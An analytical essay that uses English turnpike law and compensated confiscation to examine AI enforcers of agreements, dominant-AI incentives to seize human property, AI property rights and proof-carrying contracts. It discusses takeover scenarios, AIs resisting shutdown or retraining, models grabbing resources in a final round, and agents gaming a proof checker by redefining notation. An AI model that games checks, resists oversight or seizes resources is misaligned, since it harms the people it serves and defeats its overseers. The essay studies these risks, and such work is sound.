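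Before turnpike acts, each parish had to mend its own stretch of road with local labour and taxes, and it could not charge the travellers who wore it out. To change this, a community petitioned Parliament, explaining the problem. Members considered the petition along with any objections and counterproposals. If they passed the act, it created a trust with unpaid trustees, who could charge tolls and borrow against them. Lenders could seize the tolls if the trust fell behind on its interest. The tolls overrode a right of free passage that some towns traced to Magna Carta.

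The trustees also needed land. They first had to negotiate with each owner. If they could not agree on a price, they could appeal to a commission, which could force the owner to sell at a price it considered fair.

Suppose a new road has to cross ten farms. Each strip of land is worth £50 to its farmer, the road costs £2,000 to build, and the tolls will be worth £3,000. At £50 a strip, the land costs £500 and the road produces a gain of £500. But a road with a gap in it is useless, so every farmer can hold out for more. If each asks £150, the total cost is £3,500 and nobody builds the road. Economists call this a *holdout problem*.

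A commission can solve this problem by setting the price at £60. The farmers then receive £600 for land worth £500 to them, and £400 of the gain is left. If the commission sets the price at £30, the trust still builds the road but the farmers lose £200 between them, so their safety depends on the commission valuing the land honestly.

Bogart and Richardson tested whether Parliament passed such acts when people wanted them or when it suited its members. They compared the number of acts each year from 1700 to 1830 with the volume of foreign trade and with interest rates, both of which affect how much people gain from better roads and fields. The number of acts rose and fell with this demand. To check that Parliament was not simply busier in good years, they also looked at acts that went through the same procedures but did not change land rights. Since legislation might have increased trade,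 they also used the width of tree rings, which reflects growing weather that Parliament could not influence.

If Parliament responded to demand, the late surge in acts is less of a problem for defenders of the Revolution than Hodgson suggests, because few people may have wanted to reorganise their land before about 1750. But a study that begins in 1700 cannot show that the Revolution made Parliament responsive. Ogilvie and Carus also point out that English villages had enclosed a good deal of land before 1688. The demand that Parliament answered came from people who could organise and pay for a petition.

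### Taking with compensation

The English record suggests that growth may need a state that can override some owners, provided that it follows a known procedure and pays them. If every farmer had been able to veto the road, their farms would have been perfectly secure, but nobody could have built the road.

Compensation also changes what owners expect. The builder who saw a one-in-five chance of losing his £120 workshop expected only £96 back on his £100, so he did not build. If the Crown would pay him £100 for his loss, he would expect £116 and build. If he cares only about the average return, any payment above £20 would be enough to make him build.

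Having to pay full value also discourages the government from taking property. A government that must pay £120 for something worth £120 gains nothing by taking it, so it will do so only for a purpose worth more than £120. A forced sale at less than full value is still partly confiscation.

A strong assembly of property owners does not guarantee such a state. The German state of Württemberg had a powerful parliament of businessmen, which defended the monopolies of guilds and merchant companies. Württemberg kept its guilds until 1864. The kings of Prussia, who faced a much weaker parliament, began abolishing guilds in about 1808, and Ogilvie and Carus report that Prussia's economy grew faster. Two states cannot prove much, but the comparison is some evidence against the view that more vetoes always help.

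The promise to pay compensation is made by the same state that would have to enforce it. No court could have made Parliament keep that promise, so owners had to rely on Parliament's habits and on having people like themselves in it. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it treated the enslaved as their owners' property and set aside £20 million for the owners. *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery* puts this at more than a third of the government's annual budget, though it was less than the full value the owners claimed for the people they enslaved. *The Price of Emancipation* reports that one owner, John Beckles Hyndman, received over £40,000 for 791 people on two plantations, or just over £50 for each.

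The government could afford to compensate slave owners because it could borrow the money. It also gave some owners government stock instead of cash. Bennett and Anson, in *The Compensation Agency Business*, trace £5 million of this stock paid to owners in Barbados, Mauritius, the Cape of Good Hope and the Virgin Islands. A state with worse credit would have had to leave slavery in place or abolish it without compensation, which the owners had enough influence to make difficult.

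The enslaved people had lost far more than the owners and had no members of Parliament. They received none of the £20 million, and the act required most of them to keep working for their former owners for several years as "apprentices".

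## Why an AI able to enforce agreements could also confiscate

In the debate about England, everyone assumes that the enforcer wants something. Kings wanted money for wars, and members of Parliament wanted lower taxes or repayment of their loans. Researchers who study agreements between AI agents usually leave out what the enforcer wants, so the dilemma does not arise in their models. An *AI enforcer* is an AI system that decides whether people or AI agents kept their agreements and can impose the consequences. If it can gain from the property it controls, people have the same reason to doubt its promises as they had to doubt a king's.

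### Contracts that no agent can break

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) presents an early model of such agreements. Its agents learn by trial and error which actions earn them the most reward. One agent proposes a contract, a set of reward transfers that depend on what the agents do and always add up to zero. If the others accept, the transfers become part of everyone's rewards.

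In the Prisoner's Dilemma that *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses, two agents each decide whether to cooperate. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. Each agent therefore gains 1 by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. Now suppose they accept a contract under which an agent that refuses must pay the other 1.5, a fine that Christoffersen and colleagues also use. An agent that refuses while the other cooperates now gets 1.5 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

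Neither agent can break this contract, because the fine is part of its reward. This also means the contract needs no collector who could keep the fine.

Most work from 2025 and 2026 still assumes, in some form, an enforcer with no interests of its own. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), agents announce what they plan to do, and if all of them commit, the simulated environment makes them do it. The paper criticises earlier designs for relying on an altruistic third party, but its environment has no interests of its own either. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes a "governance engine" that watches agents and applies sanctions under public rules. A second *Institutional AI* paper (2026), on simulated markets, gives this job to a program that interprets the published rules.

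Tewolde and colleagues found that six language models rarely cooperated when left to themselves. When the models could propose and vote on contracts, they achieved about 80 per cent of the possible gain from cooperating. Playing the same game repeatedly with the same partner achieved about 59 per cent, but the researchers point out that it does not require anyone to enforce payments.

The closest thing to an AI enforcer appears in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which two language models had to cross a board and often each needed the other to pay for some of its moves. When they could only promise to pay, they broke 32 per cent of their promises on average. When they could negotiate a contract, a third model wrote down the terms and software carried them out, and the pair's joint score rose from 77 to 89 per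 cent of the maximum. In another version, the third model reread the whole negotiation at every turn and decided whether the agreement covered the next move. This gave it discretion over the players' resources, but it had nothing to gain from them.

The assumption suits these researchers, who want to know whether agents can find and accept good contracts. But their results cannot show whether agents would use an enforcer that might take their property.

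### Giving the enforcer something to gain

Suppose the enforcer charges each of the two agents 0.25 and can also take their earnings without their consent. The agents can avoid this by not using a contract, but then neither cooperates.

| What happens | Each agent's gain | Enforcer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| The agents do without a contract | 1 | 0 |
| They use the enforcer and it collects its fee | 1.75 | 0.5 |
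| They use the enforcer and it takes everything | 0 | 4 |

If the agents and the enforcer meet only once, the enforcer would take everything, so the agents do without a contract, just as the clothier did not invest. Compared with honest enforcement, each agent loses 0.75 and the enforcer loses 0.5. If they meet every year and the agents would never return after a seizure, the rule from the clothier's case applies, and the enforcer keeps its promise if its discount factor is at least 1 − 0.5/4, or 0.875.

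An enforcer with much less power could cause the same problem. Suppose it can take only 1.5 from each agent, the fine the contract requires. If it takes that amount after both have cooperated, each keeps 0.5, less than without a contract. And if an agent expects to lose 1.5 whatever it does, the fine no longer gives it a reason to cooperate.

### How much power enforcement needs

An enforcer of agreements between very capable agents would probably need more power to confiscate than an enforcer of agreements between ordinary people. This is an inference from how deterrence works. An agent motivated only by the penalty will keep a deal if it expects to lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain. Suppose that breaking the deal gains it *g*, that the enforcer catches a breach with probability *p*, and that the agent can shelter a share *r* of whatever the enforcer goes after. The enforcer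 must then be able to go after an amount *X* large enough that

*p*(1 − *r*)*X* ≥ *g*.

*X* has to be 100 if the gain is 100, the enforcer catches every breach and the agent can shelter none of its property. It rises to 200 if the enforcer catches only half of all breaches, and to 400 if the agent can also shelter half its property.

An enforcer that wants to confiscate could take 200 from this agent, twice what the agent could gain by cheating, without waiting for a breach. It could take 400 from a person who cannot shelter anything, or everything if the person has less. More capable agents are likely to make larger deals, hide breaches better and protect their property better, all of which raise the power the enforcer needs.

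Software also makes it easier to go from confiscating one owner's property to confiscating everyone's. A king's officers have to go from house to house, which gives people time to hide their silver or organise resistance. But a program that can debit one account can probably debit a million at once.

But capable agents might need less enforcement than this suggests. They could split a deal worth 100 into a hundred instalments, so that neither side ever gains more than about 1 by walking away. They could also make breaches easier to detect, which raises *p*. These methods work well for deliveries of grain or computing time, but less well for a bridge, which is useless until it is finished.

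The argument also assumes that the agent cares about losing what the enforcer can take. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how fines or confinement would deter them. Developers could try to make agents value these things, but an agent that wants its own money may conflict with the person it works for, and one that wants its freedom may resist being shut down. The enforcer might therefore have to fine the agent's owner instead, which would require power over people's property.

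### Limiting the enforcer to deposits

The parties could limit how much the enforcer can take. Suppose each party deposits 120 before a deal in which cheating would gain 100, and the enforcer can decide only who gets the deposits. The threat of losing 120 is enough to deter cheating if the enforcer reliably catches it. If the enforcer steals both deposits, each party loses 120 but keeps the rest of its property. One of the contracts Wyse and colleagues tested has a similar cap. It can transfer at most 20 points from a player, the amount earned by reaching the goal, so no player can end up below zero.

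The capacity argument therefore holds only up to the size of the deposit, but this cap makes enforcement more expensive. At 5 per cent interest, tying up a deposit of 120 for a year costs 6, and someone without savings cannot make the deal at all. If the enforcer catches only half of all breaches, each deposit has to be at least 200. Even with deposits of 120, an enforcer with a million two-party deals would hold 240 million, a tempting sum even though no single party has much at risk.

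*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) suggests that a cap on how much an AI can take can matter a great deal. In its experiment, four copies of a language model shared a pool of $120. Whatever they left in the pool doubled after each of twelve rounds, up to the original $120. In each round, three of the copies could take up to $30 each, and then the fourth decided what to take. As a "boss" it had the same $30 limit, but as a "king" it could take everything that was left. With GPT-5 in all four roles, the pool lasted the full twelve rounds in all five runs under a boss and in none under a king. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the pool collapsed in every run, whether the fourth copy was a boss or a king.

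In some of the runs that lasted, GPT-4o and o3, playing the king, took little until the final round and then took a large share, as one would expect of a ruler who knows when his rule will end. Both are older models, and Borah's king does not enforce anything, so the experiment shows only what they did when they could take.

A cap protects owners only while the enforcer cannot change it, as the first buyers of James I's baronetcies found. In *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing economies of AI agents, a software guardian freezes an agent whose reasoning strays too far from its instructions, and limits each agent to 40 uses of tools per task. Human adjudicators set these thresholds and can change them. If one person could change them alone, that person could freeze every agent by allowing no deviation at all. The deposit scheme has the same weakness if the enforcer, or whoever controls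 it, can rewrite the rule about what counts as a deposit. (Whether anyone can build an enforcer whose rules nobody can change is a technical question.)

### Punishing without taking

An enforcer might also be able to destroy value but not keep it. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), an agent can spend one token to make another agent lose three, and nobody receives those three. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests cutting off an offending agent's tools or communications, or excluding it from dealings with others. An enforcer with only these powers could ruin an agent but would not get its property, so it would lack the simplest motive for confiscation.

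An AI able to enforce agreements could still threaten to use its enforcement powers to extract payment. An agent that would lose 100 if excluded might pay almost 100 to avoid exclusion, if it believed the AI would not demand more later. The AI could thus take property by threatening to destroy it.

Rivals may also profit from a punishment that brings the enforcer nothing. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) describes simulations in which agents competed, for example for votes on social media posts, and could report one another for breaking the rules. At first, any report removed its target, which earned nothing from then on. In one set of runs, the researchers had trained half the agents on unrelated bad material, such as harmful medical advice and insecure code. These agents filed false reports against competitors, and a few tried to threaten them directly. In two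 of the three environments, the system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as the badly trained ones.

The enforcer here was a fixed rule with no interests of its own, but the agents still used it against one another. Ye and Steinhardt then tried rules that tracked each agent's reliability and penalised repeated false reports more heavily. The best version removed bad agents as successfully as the original rule and wrongly removed good ones half as often.

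### Four restraints on kings

A king may leave property alone because he wants next year's taxes. An AI enforcer that lived on fees would have a similar reason, but only as long as it needed its customers. Suppose that after robbing the two agents in the example, it could replace 0.4 of its lost 0.5 a year by putting machines to work. The discount factor it needs to stay honest would rise from 0.875 to about 0.972. An AI with no interest in income would not mind losing its fees, though it would also lack this reason to steal. (What such a system might want instead is a separate question.)

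The second restraint, the risk of removal, could be stronger for an AI than for a king, because switching off a computer does not require an army. But the switch also weakens the enforcer's promises, because a party that loses a dispute might persuade or bribe somebody to use it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) observes that an AI's commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives people a reason to hand over more control. Customers who want their contracts enforced might therefore ask for an enforcer that nobody can stop.

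People may also fail to use an off switch they have. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. According to Hammond and colleagues, its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system. If an AI enforcer served millions of people, those it had not yet robbed might also hesitate to switch it off because doing so would disrupt their own contracts. Their position would be like that of the landowners who see the king rob only the clothiers.

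Kings needed officials to confiscate property, and those officials might refuse if they expected their colleagues to refuse too. An AI enforcer that keeps the accounts can move money without asking anyone. If it runs as many copies of one model, the copies will probably reach the same decision, so they may all refuse an order to confiscate or all obey it. Taking a field or a mill would be much harder and would depend on people for longer, because the enforcer would need people or robots to remove the occupants, and other people would have to accept the new owner.

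Owners could choose between rival enforcers only before making a deal, because a party that could withdraw its deposit whenever it was about to lose could not be held to the deal. Competition would therefore protect future deals better than existing deposits, just as competition between towns protects future investments better than existing ones.

Competition may also push fees down, and an enforcer that earns little has less to lose by stealing. Customers who choose the enforcer with the lowest fees may therefore choose the one with the strongest incentive to take their deposits. If an enforcer earns 2 a year on a deal with 240 in deposits, it needs a discount factor of at least about 0.992 to stay honest. With a discount factor of 0.95, it would have to earn 12 a year.

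### Confiscation through an AI

A company or a state could use an AI enforcer to confiscate property, even if the AI had no interest in money or other motives of its own. If the AI reliably obeys, the danger depends on what its operator wants and who can stop the operator.

A company that refused to return its customers' deposits would still have to answer to the courts of a stronger state. It would also lose business, though the fee calculation shows that this may not be enough to deter it. The state is the outside enforcer that a king's subjects lacked, so the company is in roughly the position of a dishonest merchant. Customers lose this protection if the state depends on the company's system to carry out the state's own orders.

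A state that confiscates property through an AI has no court above it that can make it stop. It also depends less on officials, who might refuse to carry out the order. If an obedient AI controlled payments, the government could take money directly, and only the few people who gave the order would have to agree. Developers could build the AI to refuse unlawful orders, which would restore some of this restraint, but the government might be able to replace it with one that complied.

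The state might also need its citizens' work less. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) discuss a future in which machines do most work and the state supports people with regular payments. They describe a common worry that these payments would be insecure, because people whose labour is worth little could no longer gain influence by going on strike. They think this may be too pessimistic, since almost every developed country already supports many people who do not work, especially the elderly. But those countries still depend on the work of other citizens, many of whom have elderly parents or expect to grow old themselves.

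The most extreme remedy that Trammell and Ho consider is to give each citizen valuable machines and a switch that can shut them down or destroy them. They warn that this could be immensely risky if done badly, and offer it mainly to illustrate the idea of direct control. A state would gain little by seizing machines that their owners could wreck first. But a debtor could use the same switch when a creditor came to collect, so nobody could safely accept the machines as security for a loan.

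## Would a dominant AI have reason not to confiscate?

An AI much stronger than any government could take people's machines, and the switches that control them, before the owners had time to react. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) concludes that such an AI would often leave people something, even if it gave no weight to human welfare. His example is an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and needs zinc that people own. He applies the economics of strong rulers and weak subjects to four cases, each with people in a weaker position than the last.

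### People who can punish or leave

In the first case, people can still punish the AI, for example by capping its electricity or computing power. The AI either buys the zinc or steals it, and people then decide whether to punish a theft. The AI would rather buy the zinc than steal it and be punished. But punishing the AI also hurts people, so they do it only if the theft hurts them more. If punishing does them 20 units of harm, they punish a theft that does 30 and tolerate one that does 15.

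Thompson compares this with crime that societies tolerate because eliminating it would be too expensive. The comparison slightly understates the problem, since an AI that knows how much theft people will tolerate can keep stealing just below that amount. People who foresaw this might punish the first small theft even at a loss, but in this model the AI chooses only once.

In the second case the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control neighbouring areas, and people can move there. If the AI seizes everything, people permanently shift part of their production to a rival that takes less. It may therefore prefer to take a moderate amount every year, which Thompson calls skimming.

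Competition restrains local governments in the same way, and the two restraints share a weakness, because both depend on somebody keeping the borders open. An AI that can take everything people own can presumably stop them from leaving, unless its rivals protect them on the way. The rivals would like the newcomers' zinc, but they might do even better by agreeing to send runaways back. Thompson accepts that rival AIs might collude, and treats collusion as one way to arrive at his third case.

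### A patient AI with no rivals

In the third case nobody can leave. The AI can take a tax each year and leave people enough to keep producing, or it can seize everything now and take whatever they produce afterwards. This puts it in the position of Olson's stationary bandit. As before, S is what it gets from seizing everything and T is the yearly tax. Write s for what it gets in each year after a seizure. Taxing is worth T/(1 − *d*) to it and seizing is worth S + *d*s/(1 − *d*), so it taxes if

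*d*(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The same condition determines whether an AI with rivals skims. It adds s to the rule from the clothier's case, which left s out because nobody in that example produced anything after a seizure. The table keeps S at 160, the value of the clothier's cloth.

| Yearly tax (T) | Yearly gain after a seizure (s) | Lowest discount factor at which the AI taxes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0.8125 |
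| 30 | 20 | 0.929 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.9375 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.994 |
| 30 | 30 or more | None |

Thompson expects a dominant AI to be patient enough to have reason not to confiscate, because it could keep backups of itself and would have no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence would lie in the future. He also criticises proposals to build AIs that care only about the near future. Their supporters hope such AIs would have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown, but he thinks a short-sighted AI with great power would be especially likely to take everything. Both could be right, since short-sightedness may make an AI less likely to become dominant but more dangerous if it does.

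An AI that could last a long time may still be impatient. If it expects a rival or a newer model to displace it, it is in the same position as a king at war. When the tax is only 1 a year, it confiscates if it thinks its chance of losing power is above about 0.6 per cent a year, even if it has no other reason to discount the future. It also has less reason to wait if it can invest what it takes. Suppose machines bought with the proceeds would earn 25 per cent a year. A tax of 30 a year, starting now, is then worth only 150 to the AI, so it takes the 160 instead.

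The last row of the table is the most serious problem for this argument. Thompson defines s as what the AI can still take from people who have lost the incentive to work. But an AI that has seized a mine can also run it with machines, and s should include what they produce. If the machines would bring in 40 a year and people could pay only 30, the people would be unprotected however patient the AI was. A more patient AI would be more eager to seize the mine, because it would put more weight on the extra 10 in every later year.

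He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is impatient. By this reasoning, a patient AI would be just as dangerous if it had a better use for people's property than letting them work with it.

### Whether people would still be worth taxing

Thompson replies that people would keep a *comparative advantage* in some work, meaning that they would give up less value elsewhere by doing it than the AI would. The AI might be better than people at making zinc and still leave it to them, so that it could spend its computing power on designing nanomachines.

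*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains the principle with the example of a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant needs a full hour and charges $300. She hires the accountant anyway, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in fees.

An AI can copy itself, so it would not run short of time as the lawyer does. Salib and Goldstein expect it to run short of chips or energy instead, and the consequences for people depend on which. People can live without advanced chips, so an AI short of chips might pay them to maintain its servers and keep the chips for work it values more. But an AI short of energy, which people need to survive, would want to "seize global power production for itself and let humans starve in the dark". They suggest that a more capable AI might end the energy shortage by building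 fusion reactors, and then run short of chips instead.

Even where people keep a comparative advantage, their wages may not cover what they need to live. Suppose a technician's work saves the AI chip time worth 10 a year. The AI will pay at most 10. If the land and energy that keep the technician alive would be worth 12 a year to the AI elsewhere, they will cost the technician 12. Both sides still gain from the job, because the technician would otherwise earn nothing, but the technician cannot live on the wage. The theory of comparative advantage implies only that some wage makes both sides better off than not trading.

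It also assumes that each side keeps what it owns. It can explain why an AI would hire people who have land, but not why the AI would let them keep the land.

A dominant AI could lose a lot by trying to seize people's property. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side could expect 40 per cent of the original total from fighting, while an even split without fighting would give each 50 per cent. They also suggest that people could prepare to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might hurt an AI far more than it hurt people.

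Such preparations reduce S in Thompson's condition. If only 40 of the 160 would survive a seizure, a tax of 30 protects people from any AI with a discount factor of at least 0.25. But with a tax of 1, the discount factor must still be at least 0.975, so the threat of destruction helps much less once people produce little that the AI wants.

### One chance to take

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc. He adapts the case from a model of banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule. People move first, and can produce a lot of zinc for sale or only what they need for themselves. If they produce a lot, the AI steals it. Like the clothier, people foresee this, so they produce little and leave almost nothing to steal.

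The AI can now ignore them and do something else, or it can pay in advance for zinc that they will produce later. Let I be its gain from ignoring them, E its gain from buying the zinc, and β its discount factor over the wait for delivery. It pays in advance if

β ≥ I/E.

If E is 30 and I is 24, β must be at least 0.8. If the AI could do almost as well elsewhere, with I at 29, β must be at least about 0.967. So this case, too, depends on people producing something the AI cannot easily replace. People deliver what they promised because otherwise the AI would take what little they have.

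By the payoffs in Thompson's model, people do better here than under the patient AI if the AI pays, because they sell at the full price and pay no tax. They live at subsistence only if it does not pay. Thompson nevertheless considers them worse off here.

The model omits the possibility that the AI takes back its payment. The AI could recover money or machines when it collects the zinc, so the safest payment is something that people use up first, such as food or medical treatment. Refusing to produce also fails if the AI can force people to work. Thompson discusses enslavement separately and reasons, as in the third case, that a patient owner would feed, educate and heal its slaves as far as that increased what it could extract from them. An AI could therefore have good reason not to take everything and still keep people enslaved.

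He also considers a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing people own but ruins their surroundings as a side effect. He suggests that people might pay it to stop. But they would probably have nothing to offer an AI that needs nothing from them, and if they did own something it wanted, it might simply take it.

### AIs that fear being next

A group of AIs that owned property might protect people's property in order to protect their own. Assadi makes this argument in *The case for AI property rights* without assuming that people still produce anything. People could live entirely on rents and dividends.

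He asks why the rest of the United States does not confiscate Alaska, where property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because every other owner would then wonder who was next, and people would stop working and investing. AIs with savings would have the same worry if someone had just robbed all the humans.

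Assadi's historical example is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview from February 2026, he said industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. A civil war caused some of that collapse. The Bolsheviks also threatened nearly every owner in the country, so the episode is weaker evidence of what happens when a government robs one group and leaves the others alone.

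The argument resembles Weingast's game, with people as the clothiers and AIs as the landowners who might help them. Suppose an AI owns 100 and would get 10 as its share of people's property. It gains by joining the seizure unless the precedent creates more than a one in eleven chance that it will later lose everything. If people own so little that its share would be only 1, a chance of about 1 per cent is enough to deter it. If its share would be 100, the chance has to be above one half. On this argument, people become safer as their share of the world's wealth shrinks, whereas under a single patient AI they become less safe as their output shrinks.

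The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that AIs could confiscate property only from owners who no longer produced anything, so an AI that still did useful work would have nothing to fear. The reply was that every AI may one day be obsolete too. It will still own what it has saved, so it will not want a rule that unproductive owners lose their property.

Filan then suggested that some AIs might never become obsolete, because progress could reach a limit. Assadi, chief of staff at a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, answered that an economy keeps changing even without technical progress, and that an AI suited to one fashion may not suit the next. He added that the strongest AIs might still depend on weaker ones, which could strike or demand higher pay after seeing what had happened to people.

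But Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them. Americans who conquered Alaska could not turn it into more Americans. Assadi said on AXRP that the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck their own computers, which are easier to ruin than land. Filan thought owners might guard valuable computers much better in future, and he and Assadi left the matter open.

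These replies address a rule that takes property from useless owners. They are much weaker against a rule that only AIs may own property, because an obsolete AI is still an AI and would still be allowed to own property. Similarly, when Henry VIII took the monasteries' land, other English landowners did not have to conclude that he would take theirs.

Assadi expects AIs to differ from one another and to work alongside people in mixed organisations, so AIs versus humans would be only one of many possible divisions. He argues that denying AIs property would make that division more obvious by giving them all the same grievance. He thinks it would be much more dangerous for human society to suddenly meet a separate, far more powerful society of AIs. The closest historical case he finds is the British colonisation of Tasmania, which destroyed the native society.

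He also accepts that the argument fails if one AI quickly overtakes everybody else, since it would have no other owners to worry about. In January 2026 he put the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 per cent. The argument also fails if AIs can coordinate well enough to rob people together and still trust one another. He doubts that they could, because each would know things the others did not and might hide a back door in any system they built to enforce their agreement. His case for optimism is therefore that no AI or alliance of AIs will become dominant.

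### Can people promise property to AIs?

Assadi's argument requires people to grant AIs property and not take it back. This reverses the usual roles, since a human legislature is the ruler and the AIs are the owners who must decide whether to trust it to keep that commitment.

Salib and Goldstein also want AIs to have the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damage. At present a company that owns an AI can take whatever it earns, forbid it to make bargains and delete it. They model the result as a prisoner's dilemma in which people and AIs with conflicting goals can either attack each other or leave each other alone. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000, and its victim gets nothing. Both attack, because each side does better by attacking whatever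 the other does.

A treaty not to attack would not solve this, because after a successful attack there might be no court to hear the case and nobody left to bring it. Salib and Goldstein think that giving AIs a right not to be deleted would not be enough either. People would give something up to honor that right and get little in return, so AIs would expect them to abandon it. Ordinary trade benefits both sides. An AI might supply a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a deal of that size.

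The legislature that grants these rights can also repeal them and take everything the AIs have earned. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would then lose all later trade with the AIs. In their example, each side gains 3 from every trade, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would in general only increase the number of trades required, but it can also mean that no number of trades is enough. If *d* is the discount factor from one trade to the next, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which reaches 5,000 only if *d* is at least 0.9994. Frequent trade can meet this condition. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, 86 evenly spaced trades a year would be enough. A legislature would also have to consider what it could still get from AIs after a repeal, which is *s* again. Suppose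 people gain 30 a year by trading with AIs that own property. If they could seize the AIs' savings and then gain 35 a year by making the same AIs, or more obedient ones, work for nothing, they would gain from repeal however patient they were. The promise is believable only if AIs do better work as owners or can refuse to work. Salib and Goldstein think that bargaining might be worth more to people than coercion even with fairly weak AIs, but they don't rely on this.

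Even if trade is worth more than attack, each side may attack because it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the rights early, before AIs are dangerous. People could dominate such AIs instead, so sharing the gains with them would show good faith by giving up something people could have kept. The AIs would still have to guess whether a later legislature would feel the same.

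Salib and Goldstein expect that if some AIs did something very frightening, such as trying and failing to take power, people would unite against sharing the world with AIs. They doubt that AI rights would stand in the way. They offer this as reassurance to people, but it should worry AIs, because an AI that had harmed nobody could lose its property for what others had done. Even a legislature that was neither greedy nor impatient could do this out of fear, which the gains from trade might not restrain.

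A legislature could also leave AIs' property rights in place but tax them until they are worthless. Salib and Goldstein note that foreign companies and immigrants often cannot vote, yet few governments tax them that heavily, because the tax would destroy the trade. But a foreign company can usually withdraw, and its home government may speak for it. An AI might find it harder to move, since Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any broad right to privacy and the right to copy themselves without oversight. The Jews of medieval England had no vote, and the Crown taxed them into poverty once it had other lenders.

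*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) proposes a stronger form of property, in which an AI would own the computing resources it needs and its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. This ownership would be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. It could protect an AI from a bad bargain, but it would probably also prevent the AI from using its computers as collateral for a loan, as strict settlements prevented English landowners from mortgaging their estates. A later legislature could still change the law that made the right inalienable.

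England's creditors seem to have been safest when their political allies controlled Parliament. AIs without votes would likewise need human allies who stood to lose from a repeal, such as customers with unfinished contracts, or taxpayers who owed less because AIs also paid tax. These people would have good reason to defend the AIs they dealt with, but much less reason to defend an obsolete AI living on its savings.

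## Can the promise be built into the enforcer?

A legislature can repeal any right it grants, and Charles I could always seize the silver in the Tower. Neither could show that its promise was impossible to break. Software might be different, because people can read a program before they rely on it, and a machine can reject any instruction that the program does not allow. If an AI enforcer were unable to take deposits, its customers would not have to trust its intentions.

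### A proof before every payment

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent cannot act until it has proved that the action complies with an agreement. The system is meant for agents that shop or do jobs for people, but the same method could bind an AI enforcer.

The parties first write their agreement in a formal language that a computer can check. The agreement contains clauses that must always hold, such as a spending limit. It may also set a goal that releases payment when met, and a deadline after which the money goes back. The agent then runs inside a sealed software environment called the Airlock, which holds the money, passwords and documents that the contract covers. The agent can affect these only by sending requests.

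With each request, the agent must send a mathematical proof that the action complies with every clause, regardless of what the outside service replies or what the agent cannot see. The Airlock itself writes the statement to be proved. This matters because AI agents have cheated another proof-checking system by redefining its notation so that they only had to prove something trivial. A small program checks the proof. If the proof fails, the action does not go ahead and the agent gets an error message.

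The agent's motives make no difference. In one example, a travel agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The contract requires a rating of at least 7 and the hotel is unrated, so the agent cannot prove that the booking is allowed. It asks for a rating, gets a 5, and still cannot make the booking.

The method uses a ledger to keep payments within a budget. Suppose the contract limits spending to €2,000. Before the Airlock asks a payment provider to issue a payment instruction, it records the most the instruction could cost, and it never removes or lowers an entry. If the entries total €900, the agent can prove another instruction safe only if that instruction could cost no more than €1,100.

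The order of these steps is important. If the ledger counted only completed payments, the agent could issue two instructions for €1,100 before either merchant charged anything, and the bill would reach €2,200. With the entries made first, the following holds at every moment:

total charged ≤ total of the limits issued ≤ total of the ledger entries ≤ €2,000.

For an AI enforcer, the clause might allow two parties' deposits to go only to those two parties. The enforcer then could not pay itself, however capable it was. It could still award both deposits to the wrong party, perhaps for a bribe. When a clause needs a judgment that no formula can give, Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an "expert", such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, whose verdict counts as true even if it is wrong. The Airlock records the verdict, so nobody can keep asking until they get the answer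 they want.

### What the proof takes for granted

Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the clauses hold even if the agent is malicious and checked the proofs by computer. But several of the theorem's premises concern companies and machines outside the contract.

In the ledger example, the first inequality depends on the payment provider. If it lets merchants exceed their limits by 5 per cent and the ledger doesn't allow for this, €2,000 of entries can become €2,100 of charges. The agent must also have no other way into the account, the proof checker must be sound, and the Airlock must run the program that the parties agreed on. They can check the program by remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a record of the software it is running. That lets them use a machine whose owner they don't trust, but they presumably still have to trust whoever made the chip.

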